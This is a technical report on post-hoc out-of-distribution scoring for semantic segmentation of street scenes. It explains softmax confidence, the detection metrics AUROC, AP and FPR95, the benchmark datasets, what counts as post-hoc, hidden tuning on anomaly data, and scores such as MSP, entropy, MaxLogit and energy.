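# Post-hoc out-of-distribution scoring for semantic segmentation: what it needs, what it delivers and where it fails

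## Segmentation classifiers, unknown objects and how detection is measured

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class from a fixed list, such as road, building, person or car. Neural networks now do this accurately enough to be useful in automated driving, medical imaging and industrial inspection. However, a street may contain things that are not on the list. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) gives lost cargo, wildlife and road debris as typical cases. A network that has no class for deer will still give a deer's pixels one of the classes it has.

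Out-of-distribution (OOD) segmentation is the task of finding pixels that belong to unknown objects. Most of the research concerns road scenes, where a missed obstacle can cause a crash. Post-hoc methods use an already trained network to compute a score for each pixel, without changing the network.

### One pixel through a segmenter

A segmenter, meaning a trained network of this kind, takes a colour image and returns one class per pixel. Consider one pixel on the flank of a dog crossing the road, in a street photograph 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high. The pixel starts as three numbers, for red, green and blue. An encoder, a long stack of network layers, turns the image into a coarser grid of activations, each of which depends on a wide patch of the scene. A decoder then brings the grid back towards full resolution. By the end the pixel has a feature vector *z*, a list of numbers that represents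 it and its surroundings. In the DeepLabv3+ network that Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie (2025) used for their experiments in *SupLID*, this vector has 304 entries.

The last layer holds one learned weight vector *w* and one offset *b* for each of the K known classes. It computes a raw value, the logit, for every class *k*:

ℓₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ

The softmax function then turns the K logits into probabilities:

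pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_K))

The class with the highest probability becomes the pixel's label. Suppose there are only three classes and the dog pixel has logits of 4 for road, 2 for person and 1 for car. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives 84% road, 11% person and 4% car, so the classifier labels the dog pixel as road.

There is no mistake in that arithmetic. Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so nothing is left over for "none of these". Even a network with 19 classes and no preference at all, at about 5% each, would output one of the 19. Softmax also throws away the overall level of the logits. Values of −6, −8 and −9 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, although in that case no class has a high value. A high probability therefore means that one known class came out well ahead of the others,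 which is a weaker statement than that the class fits. (Whether an 84% prediction is right 84% of the time is a separate matter, called calibration.)

Segmentation networks can assign a known class to an unknown object with high confidence. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a then state-of-the-art segmenter doing this when it labelled a tiger in a street scene "person". Low confidence doesn't reliably indicate an unknown object either. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (Lis, Nakka and colleagues, 2019) reports that the uncertain regions in driving scenes tended not to coincide with the unknown objects. Some newer segmenters use mask classification, which predicts whole regions and a class for each, but their classes also come from a fixed list.

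### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and two kinds of shift

A pixel is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same kind of data as the training set and shows one of the training classes. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution. *Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) formally separates two types of shift that this definition covers. Let P be the distribution of images and labels in training, and Q the distribution in use. Covariate shift changes the images (Q_X ≠ P_X) but not the set of classes, while semantic shift changes the set of classes.

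A familiar street photographed at night is an example of covariate shift, and the segmenter should still label the cars in it as cars. A cow standing in that street by day is an example of semantic shift. No available label is right for the cow, so the segmenter should not assign it one. Unless otherwise stated, "OOD" and "unknown" from here on refer to semantic shift, meaning pixels of an object whose class was absent from training.

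*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, and in principle they are. They are harder to separate in real images because new classes also bring new appearances, as the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also describes operational changes to autonomous systems that cause both shifts at once. A score that responds to anything unfamiliar will then flag both an unknown object, such as a cow, and a new condition, such as darkness. Gao and colleagues found that even networks trained to detect unknown objects assigned high uncertainty to cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unusual clothes. Networks trained to cope with new conditions often missed the unknown objects.

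It can also be unclear which objects belong to the known classes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of whether vans and rickshaws should count as unknown to a network that has learned "car". The paper also notes that training images contain regions marked "void", which the training procedure ignores. Objects in those regions have no class, but the network has processed them many times.

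Papers also define "anomaly" differently. Shoeb and colleagues use the word only for rare examples within the known distribution, such as an odd-looking vehicle, while Chan and colleagues use it for objects that fit none of the training classes. The benchmark names below follow Chan and colleagues' usage.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector consists of a score function *s*, which assigns a real number to each pixel of an image, and a threshold δ, above which a pixel is flagged. Shoeb and colleagues define the score so that a higher value means the pixel is more likely to be unknown, and all scores from here on follow that convention. Many papers use the reverse. Udayangani and colleagues, for instance, give known pixels high scores and flag those below the threshold. Negating the score converts one convention into the other. Setting δ without any examples of unknown objects is a separate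 problem, which benchmarks mostly avoid by evaluating many thresholds.

### AUROC, AP and FPR95 on ten pixels

Three measures appear in nearly all of this literature. All three can be computed by hand on a toy example of ten pixels, two of which lie on a dog.

| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shows | edge of a car | dog | dog | fence | tree | person | wall | car | sky | road |
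| Status | known | unknown | unknown | known | known | known | known | known | known | known |

The top-ranked pixel is a false alarm on the outline of a car. Such errors are common in practice. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) observed in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that scores based on softmax or logits are high along the borders between classes.

**AUROC** is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unknown pixels caught against the share of known pixels falsely flagged as the threshold falls. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unknown pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. Two unknown and eight known pixels make 16 pairs. Each dog pixel outscores seven of the eight known pixels, so 14 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 87.5%. Random scores give 50%, and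 reversing the score order would give 12.5% here.

**AP**, or average precision, combines precision, the share of flagged pixels that are unknown, with recall, the share of unknown pixels that the detector flags. When the threshold falls far enough to flag the first dog pixel, the detector has flagged two pixels, one of them correctly, so precision is 1/2. At the second dog pixel, precision is 2/3. AP is the mean of these two values, about 58%. Papers often call it AUPR or AUPRC because it approximates the area under the precision-recall curve.

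**FPR95** is the share of known pixels falsely flagged as unknown at the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown ones, so a lower value is better. With two unknown pixels and eight known ones, the threshold has to catch both unknown pixels. If it also flags one known pixel, FPR95 is 12.5%.

If we replace each known pixel with 100 copies that have the same score, the dog becomes rarer, with 800 known pixels and still two unknown ones. AUROC stays at 87.5% and FPR95 at 12.5%, because both use proportions within each group. The two precision values, however, fall to 1/101 and 2/102, because 100 known pixels now rank above the dog. AP therefore drops from 58% to about 1.5%, even though the ranking is as good as before.

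Street scenes are much closer to this second case. In an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, an obstacle filling 0.1% of the frame covers about 2,000 pixels. Even an FPR95 of 1% would mean about 21,000 false-positive pixels, roughly ten for every correctly flagged one. On the simulated StreetHazards data, the best scoring method that Hendrycks and colleagues tested reached an AUROC of 89.3% but an AP of 10.6%.

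For this reason Blum and colleagues rejected ROC-based measures as unsuitable for their benchmark and ranked methods by AP, with FPR95 as a second measure chosen with safety in mind. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) had argued more generally, in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, that readers of a ROC plot easily misjudge how reliable a classifier's alarms are when the data are imbalanced. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AP is not generally the better measure for comparing models under imbalance, and that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positive cases are frequent. AP captures the share of false alarms, which matters when something downstream has to act on a detector's alarms. AUROC remains useful as a measure of ranking that does not depend on how rare the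 target is.

That last property matters when comparing datasets. Random scores have an expected AP equal to the share of unknown pixels, which Blum and colleagues put at 0.3% in one of their test sets and 2.5% in another. An AP figure thus means little without its dataset. Udayangani and colleagues report results for the simplest score, based on the highest softmax probability, with one and the same segmenter:

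| Dataset | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 89.4% | 5.0% | 40.3% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 78.9% | 40.8% | 60.3% |

The score's AP is eight times as high on the anomaly track, but its AUROC and FPR95 are clearly worse there. AP is higher because unknown objects fill far more of the image in that dataset.

Results also depend on how pixels are pooled and whether the measure counts pixels or regions. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of the whole test set, while Hendrycks and colleagues compute each measure per image and average the results to save memory. Because all three measures count pixels, one large object can outweigh many small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore add a component-level F1 score, which counts connected regions found, missed and falsely detected. On their obstacle data, the highest-softmax-probability score has an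 AP of 15.7% but a component F1 of only 6.9%.

### The benchmark datasets

Nearly all segmenters in this field are trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them in Germany (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). It has 2,975 finely labelled training images, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The annotators used 30 classes, of which 19 are frequent enough for the benchmark, and those 19 are the known classes. The team recorded from spring to autumn and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. A test image with an unknown object can therefore also differ from Cityscapes in weather, camera or country, and the size of this domain gap varies a good deal between benchmarks.

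| Test set | Images | Unknown objects | Gap from Cityscapes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 100 public, 275 hidden | Real, mostly small road hazards | Small: same camera setup, but side streets, industrial areas and car parks | Blum and colleagues |
| Fishyscapes Static | 30 public, 1,000 hidden | Animals, furniture and other cut-outs pasted into the scene | Very small: Cityscapes validation images, some with artificial fog | Blum and colleagues |
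| RoadAnomaly | 60 public | Animals, rocks, lost tyres and construction equipment in web photographs | Large: other viewpoints and camera heights | Lis and colleagues |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC), anomaly track | 10 public, 100 with hidden labels | 26 types, anywhere in web photographs | Large: scenes from around the world, some with snow | Chan and colleagues |
| SMIYC, obstacle track | 30 public, 327 with hidden labels | 31 types, all on the road ahead | Considerable: other road surfaces, night, snow | Chan and colleagues |
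| StreetHazards | 1,500 | 250 three-dimensional models placed in simulated towns | Not applicable: separate training set of 5,125 images and 12 classes | Hendrycks and colleagues |

Pasting objects into existing images keeps the background familiar but leaves traces of the editing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the lighting and orientation of the Fishyscapes cut-outs do not match their surroundings, so a method could detect the editing rather than the object. They instead rendered objects inside a driving simulator, with consistent lighting and weather. This removes the artefacts, but the images are no longer real photographs.

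RoadAnomaly has real photographs but very few of them, so *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) left it out of its main experiments. Chan and colleagues built the SMIYC anomaly track from RoadAnomaly by dropping the weaker images, correcting labels and adding 68 new photographs, for a total of 100. About a third of the track therefore comes from RoadAnomaly, so good results on both are not independent. The two SMIYC tracks also differ greatly from each other, with unknown objects covering 13.8% of all pixels in the anomaly track and obstacles covering 0.12% in the obstacle track.

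Many papers report SMIYC results on the 10 and 30 public images, which can overstate a method's performance. Udayangani and colleagues report results for the energy score, which is computed from the logits, on both the public images and the official test set. On the obstacle track, its FPR95 rises from 4.5% on the public images to 15.5% on the official test set, and its AP falls from 34.5% to 24.8%.

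Which part of the image is scored can matter even more than the choice of images. The obstacle track scores only the road area, and Lis and colleagues found that telling unexpected objects from road alone is easier than finding them in a whole scene. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, using the original Lost and Found dataset, the parent of the Fishyscapes version. Their detector compares image patches with stored prototypes of each known class. Within the road region, it reached an AP of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8%. Over the full frame, AP fell to 0.2%, barely above the 0.12% of pixels that obstacles occupy, and FPR95 rose to 70.5%.

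Some of that collapse may come from the labels. According to Blum and colleagues, the original Lost and Found labels cover only the obstacles and, coarsely, the road, although de Martino and colleagues describe the annotation as complete. Flagging an unfamiliar object beside the road therefore counts as a false alarm, and Lis and colleagues found one such object, an unlabelled garbage bin. Road-only scoring applies to the SMIYC obstacle track, but de Martino and colleagues present it as the rule throughout Fishyscapes and SMIYC. Blum and colleagues labelled the background in Fishyscapes Lost and Found so that the whole image could count, and unknown objects in the SMIYC anomaly track may appear anywhere.

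## What makes a detector post-hoc

Benchmarks list detectors side by side even when one needs only the segmenter's output probabilities and another needs a complete new training run. Detectors that leave the trained network unchanged are usually called "post-hoc", but papers define the term differently.

### A definition with two conditions

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write a detection score as a function s(x, f, D) of an input x, a trained model f and the training data D. In segmentation, x is an image, f is the segmenter, and the function returns one number per pixel. D is optional, since many scores use no training data. Such a score is post-hoc if computing it meets two conditions:

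1. The weights of f do not change.
2. The classes that f predicts do not change.

The first condition excludes any method that retrains, fine-tunes or redesigns the segmenter. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020), for example, replaces each logit with a quotient of two learned functions. The classifier trains on known classes only, but it has to be trained in this form, so the method cannot be added to a finished network.

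The second condition does not follow from the first. ReAct, a method for image classifiers, clips unusually high activations before the last layer computes the logits. The weights stay the same, but the clipped activations can change the top class. The system therefore has to take its labels from an ordinary run of the network and use the clipped run only for the score. Detectors that work this way on the same network all have the same accuracy on known classes. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026), five detectors on the same ImageNet classifier all have an accuracy of 76.18%. Retraining can change accuracy, which is why Blum and colleagues also report segmentation quality on the original Cityscapes validation images.

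Papers differ in how strictly they use the term "post-hoc". *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) describes post-hoc methods as needing no access to the original training data, which would exclude every score that uses D. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* (2022) uses the term more loosely and describes training a detector for a pretrained network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) divides post-hoc methods into those that operate in a calibration step and those that operate at inference time, when the network processes new inputs.

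### Levels of access

Two post-hoc scores can still differ greatly in how much of the network they need to reach.

| Access needed | Example | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Highest softmax probability, entropy | An interface that returns only class labels |
| Logits | Largest logit, energy score | An interface that returns only probabilities |
| Internal features | ReAct, distances between feature vectors | A packaged model that exposes only its final output |
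| Gradients | ODIN | Software that can run the network forwards but not backwards |
| Training data | Class means, stored reference vectors | Deleted or confidential data |
| A second pretrained model | Refinement with object outlines | Too little memory or computing time |

The first four rows go progressively deeper into the network. The last two are separate requirements that can be added to any of the first four.

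A vendor's interface that returns only a class label for each pixel rules out every score in the first four rows. If it returns probabilities, more is possible than one might expect. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log pₖ = ℓₖ − log(exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_K))

The last term is the same for every class, so the probabilities determine the differences between logits. These differences are enough to apply a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before softmax. The new probability of class k is pₖ^(1/T) divided by the sum of this expression over all classes. For the dog pixel with 84% road, 11% person and 4% car, a temperature of 2 gives 63%, 23% and 14%. However, softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and no calculation on the probabilities can recover it. An interface that rounds its probabilities also loses the small ones.

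Scores based on features need the vector *z* or activations from earlier layers. Many also need the training data at least once. The Mahalanobis score, for example, measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much features normally vary in each direction. Someone first has to run training images through the network to compute those means and a covariance matrix. For 19 classes and vectors of 304 entries, these are fewer than 100,000 numbers, which a supplier could deliver with the network while keeping the images private. Nearest-neighbour scores compare *z* with individual stored vectors, so the deployed system has to include a collection of reference vectors.

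### ODIN and its need for gradients

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, is the standard example of a post-hoc method that needs gradients. It first runs the image through the network and computes the highest softmax probability S at a chosen temperature. It then works backwards through the network to find how each colour value in the image affects S, and shifts every value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises S:

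x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

A second run on the altered image x̃ gives the final score. Liang and colleagues observed that this step tends to raise S more for known images than for unknown ones. With a classifier trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, temperature and perturbation together cut the share of unknown images accepted as known from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. (This swaps the roles of known and unknown in FPR95 as defined earlier.)

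ODIN meets both conditions. It uses the gradient to change the image, not the weights, and takes the class label from the original image. But it needs a complete, differentiable copy of the network, which remote interfaces and many optimised inference packages do not provide. Some other methods take gradients with respect to the weights. GradNorm uses the size of these gradients as its score but never updates the weights, so it is also post-hoc.

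ODIN was designed for one score per image, but a segmentation model produces a score for each of about two million pixels, and each score depends on a wide patch of the scene. Computing a separate perturbation for every pixel would take about two million backward passes. An implementation therefore has to combine the pixel scores before taking the gradient, and different ways of combining them give different versions of ODIN.

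### Cases at the edge of the definition

Fitting a single temperature is clearly post-hoc. It leaves the weights unchanged, and dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so the predicted class cannot change. It still matters which images were used to fit the temperature.

**Storing class means** is also post-hoc because the definition includes D, although the strict usage that forbids access to training data would exclude it. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts only fitting by backpropagation as training, so computing a mean or fitting a logistic regression does not count as training.

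**Training a small module on frozen features.** This case is harder. Nayal, Shoeb and Güney (2024), in *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects*, first train a segmenter on the known classes and then freeze it completely. Next they paste foreign objects into the training images and train an "unknown estimation module", a three-layer network that takes features from the frozen backbone. The module estimates how well a pixel fits the pasted objects (p_out) and how well it fits known objects in general (p_in). The score combines both with the segmenter's largest logit:

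s = log p_out − log p_in − maxₖ ℓₖ

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) also trains a small classifier on frozen features to separate known pixels from pasted objects. The classifier outputs a distribution over probabilities instead of a single value, to avoid confident mistakes on rare known classes and on unknown objects that look unlike the pasted ones. It averages an AP of 90.9% and an FPR95 of 2.5% over five test sets.

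Both modules leave the segmenter's weights and predictions unchanged, so they meet the two conditions. However, they do not fit the form s(x, f, D), because the score also depends on outlier images and newly trained weights. The literature is divided on such cases. The medical survey puts them in a separate category, "independent training", and *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), which trains an auxiliary network beside an unmodified one, presents post-hoc methods as its competitors. These modules are best described as post-hoc additions to a segmenter but not post-hoc scores in the narrow sense, which is how this report uses the term from here on. Comparing such a module with the highest softmax probability measures the value of the outlier images as well as the quality of the scoring rule.

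**Refining an existing score.** *Objectomaly*, by Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), starts from the score map of an existing detector. It gets object masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects without naming them, and replaces the scores within each mask with their average. If a mask contained four pixels with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, all four would receive 0.6. Filters then sharpen the object boundaries. None of these steps involves further training, and Song and colleagues call the method post-hoc.

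The refinement itself is post-hoc, but whether the whole system is depends on the detector underneath. Here that detector is Mask2Anomaly, which trains on outlier data, according to Nayal and colleagues. Objectomaly's best reported results, including an AP of 97.0%, therefore don't show what the same refinement would achieve on an ordinary segmenter.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) leaves out the classifier and uses only publicly available pretrained models. To outline the road, it prompts SAM 2 with three points low in the image that mark road, two points higher up that mark non-road, and a box around the lower 70% of the frame. Each pixel's score is 1 − σ(ℓ), where ℓ is SAM 2's logit for "road" at that pixel and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps logits to values between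 0 and 1. Pixels that SAM 2 does not recognise as road therefore score high.

The pipeline groups high-scoring pixels into connected regions, then removes very small regions and large ones at the bottom edge of the image, where the car's own bonnet appears. A second network estimates depth from the single image. If a region has nearly the same depth as the ring of road around it, the pipeline discards it as a flat feature such as a manhole cover or a road marking.

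The deployed segmenter's weights and predictions stay the same only because the score doesn't use the segmenter. The score has the form s(x, g), where g stands for the other models, so it would be the same for any segmenter, even one that had learned the object's class. The formula also gives a high score to an ordinary car on the road, because the car is not road. The method is a useful but separate obstacle detector, not a post-hoc score for the deployed classifier.

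On the SMIYC obstacle track, where every target lies on the road, the pipeline has an AP of 51.3%, compared with 30.7% for the best uncertainty-based method in the comparison. On the anomaly track, where objects can appear anywhere, its AP is 14.6%, little more than the roughly 14% expected from random scores. Varghese and colleagues attribute the weak result to the pipeline's deliberate focus on the road.

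### Training-free, unsupervised and free of OOD data

Three other labels often appear beside "post-hoc", and none of them means the same thing.

"Training-free" means that a method involves no training beyond that of the models it starts from. Such a method can still use information about unknown objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a training-free method built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A variant with additional prompts for OOD content scores higher on several benchmarks. Neither version trains on outlier images, but the additional prompts give the variant some information about what to detect.

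"Unsupervised" usually means that a method does not learn from labelled anomalies, and Blum and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense. Such a method still depends on other labels, because the segmenter learned from millions of labelled pixels and class means require class labels.

"Free of OOD data" is the strictest of the three if it covers every stage, including the choice of settings. Hölle and colleagues classify segmentation methods by whether the segmenter stays frozen and, separately, by whether outlier images are used in training. The comparison in *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021) also has separate columns for retraining and OOD data. Whether OOD data is used for tuning is a further distinction.

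| Method | Post-hoc score | Training-free | Free of OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ODIN as first published | Yes | Yes | No, settings tuned on OOD images |
| Redesigned classifier of Hsu and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Unknown estimation module | Only in the wider sense | No | No |
| SAM 2 with depth | No, ignores the segmenter | Yes | None for training, but some in method design |

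### Settings chosen on images with anomalies

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) gives the usual case for post-hoc detectors, which is that they avoid retraining, preserve accuracy and need no prior exposure to OOD data. The third advantage often fails in practice because a detector may have a temperature, perturbation size, clipping level or number of neighbours that somebody chooses using OOD data.

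For ODIN, Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε. They held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, selected the combination that worked best on them, and tested on the rest of the same dataset. The network never trained on OOD images, but they tuned the detector separately for each OOD dataset. According to Hsu and colleagues, the original Mahalanobis method went further by also using a mixture of known and OOD images to fit the weights with which it combines several network layers.

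Tuning settings on OOD data was normal practice for some time. *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (2023) notes that, among the post-hoc methods it reviews, only the highest softmax probability and the energy score have no settings that must be tuned this way. Even the energy score has a temperature that can be tuned. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, searches over five temperatures for the energy score and 70 combinations of two settings for GEN, another score it uses.

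The choice of OOD images for tuning can change even the ranking of detectors, as Mondal and colleagues found when they tuned several newer ones on different OOD sets. In one of their experiments, a detector with seven settings had to tell the everyday objects of CIFAR-100 from handwritten digits. Its AUROC was 51.8%, close to guessing, when it was tuned on images of random noise, and 78.7% when it was tuned on held-out known classes. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of OOD images hardly mattered, which may hold for ODIN's two settings.

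A detector can be tuned without real OOD images. Hsu and colleagues choose the ε that most increases the score of known validation images, assuming that unknown images will gain less. They fix the temperature at 1,000, a value taken from the original ODIN experiments, so it still reflects some experience with OOD data. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) finds no principled way to choose ε without OOD samples and sets it to zero, which removes the perturbation.

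Mondal and colleagues instead hide some of the known classes, train new copies of the network on the others, and tune the detector to recognise the hidden ones. They then use the tuned settings with the original network, which stays frozen. On standard benchmarks the results are mostly close to those from tuning on OOD images, but AUROC is more than three percentage points lower in some cases. The method requires training many additional networks, which they warn could take a lot of compute for segmentation. Classes are also hard to hide in street scenes. Hiding the class "car" would mean removing cars from nearly every training image, or marking them as void and letting the network process them anyway.

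Tuning a detector on anomalies is legitimate if the test is independent of the tuning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, criticise earlier work for choosing settings on test samples, and provide validation images whose classes do not occur in the OOD test data. In segmentation, Blum and colleagues allow tuning on the public Fishyscapes images, which contain anomalies, but forbid training on them. They also created a third dataset, Fishyscapes Web, and planned to update it every three months with new objects from the internet, so that submitted detectors would be tested on objects nobody could have tuned them for. These precautions make the measured performance more credible, but a user who has no anomalous images still cannot repeat the tuning on a different segmenter.

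### How to check a paper for hidden tuning

An "OOD data" column in a results table describes the training data but doesn't show where a detector's settings came from. Chan and colleagues, for example, list ODIN and the Mahalanobis score as using no OOD data, which leaves open whether the two methods' settings were tuned on it. That information is usually in the implementation section or the appendix.

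A reader can start by listing everything that was chosen: numerical settings, the network layer, text or point prompts, and the rules for cleaning up the score map. For each choice, the paper should state which images were used to make it. Warning signs include different settings for different test sets and an ablation study (a comparison of design variants) run on the same data as the headline results. A value copied from an earlier paper needs tracing back to that paper. If the method builds on an existing detector, that detector's training data belong on the list too.

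Varghese and colleagues state that they did not tune the two region-size limits in their SAM 2 pipeline, 200 and 500 pixels, on the evaluation data. But they compared three prompt designs on Lost and Found, where the APs were 4.5%, 24.5% and 71.1%, adopted the best, and then reported 71.5% on that dataset's test split as a benchmark result. They also added the size filters after studying false alarms in a set of street videos, where removing small regions raised the component F1 score from 2.9% to 23.0%. Even if the limits were not tuned, the decision to filter came from data on which they also report results. Their obstacle-track result is stronger evidence, because that test set's labels are hidden and they did not use it to compare designs.

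## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs

The simplest post-hoc scores use only a pixel's logits or softmax probabilities. Researchers proposed nearly all of them for whole-image classifiers and later applied the same formulas pixel by pixel.

In the formulas below, pₖ and ℓₖ are again the probability and the logit of class k, and logarithms are natural.

| Score | Formula | Needs |
|---|---|---|
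| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 1 − maxₖ pₖ | Probabilities |
| Entropy | −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ | Probabilities |
| KL matching | minⱼ KL(p ‖ dⱼ) | Probabilities, plus the average prediction dⱼ for each class j |
| MaxLogit | −maxₖ ℓₖ | Logits |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ) | Logits |

### Scores based on probabilities

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the highest softmax probability as a baseline detector, since a classifier tends to be less confident about inputs unlike its training data. They also recognized that these probabilities can be misleadingly high. One of their classifiers, trained on handwritten digits, gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%. Such high values can arise because softmax uses the exponential function, which turns a modest lead in logits into a large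 lead in probability.

However, detection only requires the classifier to be less confident on unknown inputs than on known ones, and it often was. Although a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of unrelated scenes, MSP separated those photographs from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 95%.

Entropy, introduced by Claude Shannon in 1948, takes all the class probabilities into account. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable. Two pixels whose top class has a probability of 50% have the same MSP, but their entropy can differ. It is 0.69 if a single other class has the remaining 50%, and 2.14 if the remainder is spread evenly over 18 other classes.

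The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Papers turn the KL divergence into an OOD score in different ways. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the divergence from the uniform distribution, in which every class has probability 1/K. This equals log K minus the entropy, so a small divergence suggests an OOD pixel, and pixels are ranked exactly as they are by entropy. In their tests, the results were also highly correlated with those of MSP.

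Hendrycks and colleagues later introduced KL matching, which compares a prediction with the typical prediction for each class. For each class j, it averages the softmax outputs of all validation images that the network assigns to that class. This gives a template dⱼ and requires no labels. A new input's score is the KL divergence of its softmax output from the closest template. Suppose a network typically gives cyclists 55% "rider" and 40% "person". A new pixel with these probabilities has a low MSP but almost no divergence from the rider template, so KL matching would treat it as in-distribution.

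On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, KL matching had an average AP of 59.7%, compared with 37.0% for MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless preferred a simpler logit-based score that needs no templates.

### Scores based on logits

That simpler score, MaxLogit, is meant to avoid a side effect of softmax, which makes similar classes compete for probability. Suppose a pixel has logits of 10 for both car and truck and much lower values for everything else. MSP drops to about 50%, although the pixel clearly shows a vehicle and only the type is in doubt. MaxLogit uses the largest logit, which is still 10.

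The benefit should therefore grow with the number of similar classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues found this pattern. On CIFAR-10, which has ten quite distinct classes, MaxLogit improved the average AUROC over MSP by only 0.14 percentage points. With a classifier for 365 scene types, it raised AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. MaxLogit also helped in street segmentation, even though street segmenters have few classes. On BDD-Anomaly, a set of real street photographs with motorcycles, bicycles and trains as the unknown classes, it lowered FPR95 from 24.5% to 14.0% and raised AP from 3.7% to 5.4%.

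The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. It borrows its name and its formula from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a state of low energy. The general version has a temperature T:

E = −T log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ / T)

With the usual T = 1, this is the negative "log-sum-exp" of the logits. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes log-sum-exp as a smooth approximation of the largest logit. With K classes, the largest exponential makes up at least 1/K of the sum, so log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, which is 2.94 for 19 classes.

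The two logit scores are also related to MSP. For the top class, the earlier formula for log pₖ becomes

log maxₖ pₖ = maxₖ ℓₖ − log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

MSP thus depends on the difference between the quantities that MaxLogit and energy use separately. Liu and colleagues argue that both quantities tend to be high for known inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes useful information. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on one of its own test images and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but the log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

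At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the energy score reduced the share of unknown images accepted as known from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six sets of unknown images. AUROC, which measures the ranking across all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9% on average and fell on two of the six sets.

### Two pixels on which the scores disagree

The scores can conflict, as an example with the classes road, pavement and sky shows. Suppose pixel A has logits of (4, 3, −5) and pixel B has logits of (4, 2, 2). Softmax gives A probabilities of 73.1%, 26.9% and 0.01%, so pavement is the only plausible alternative to road. It gives B 78.7%, 10.7% and 10.7%, so road has a clearer lead but both alternatives remain plausible.

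| Quantity | Pixel A | Pixel B | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.731 | 0.787 | A (lower value) |
| Entropy | 0.583 | 0.666 | B (higher value) |
| Largest logit | 4 | 4 | Tie |
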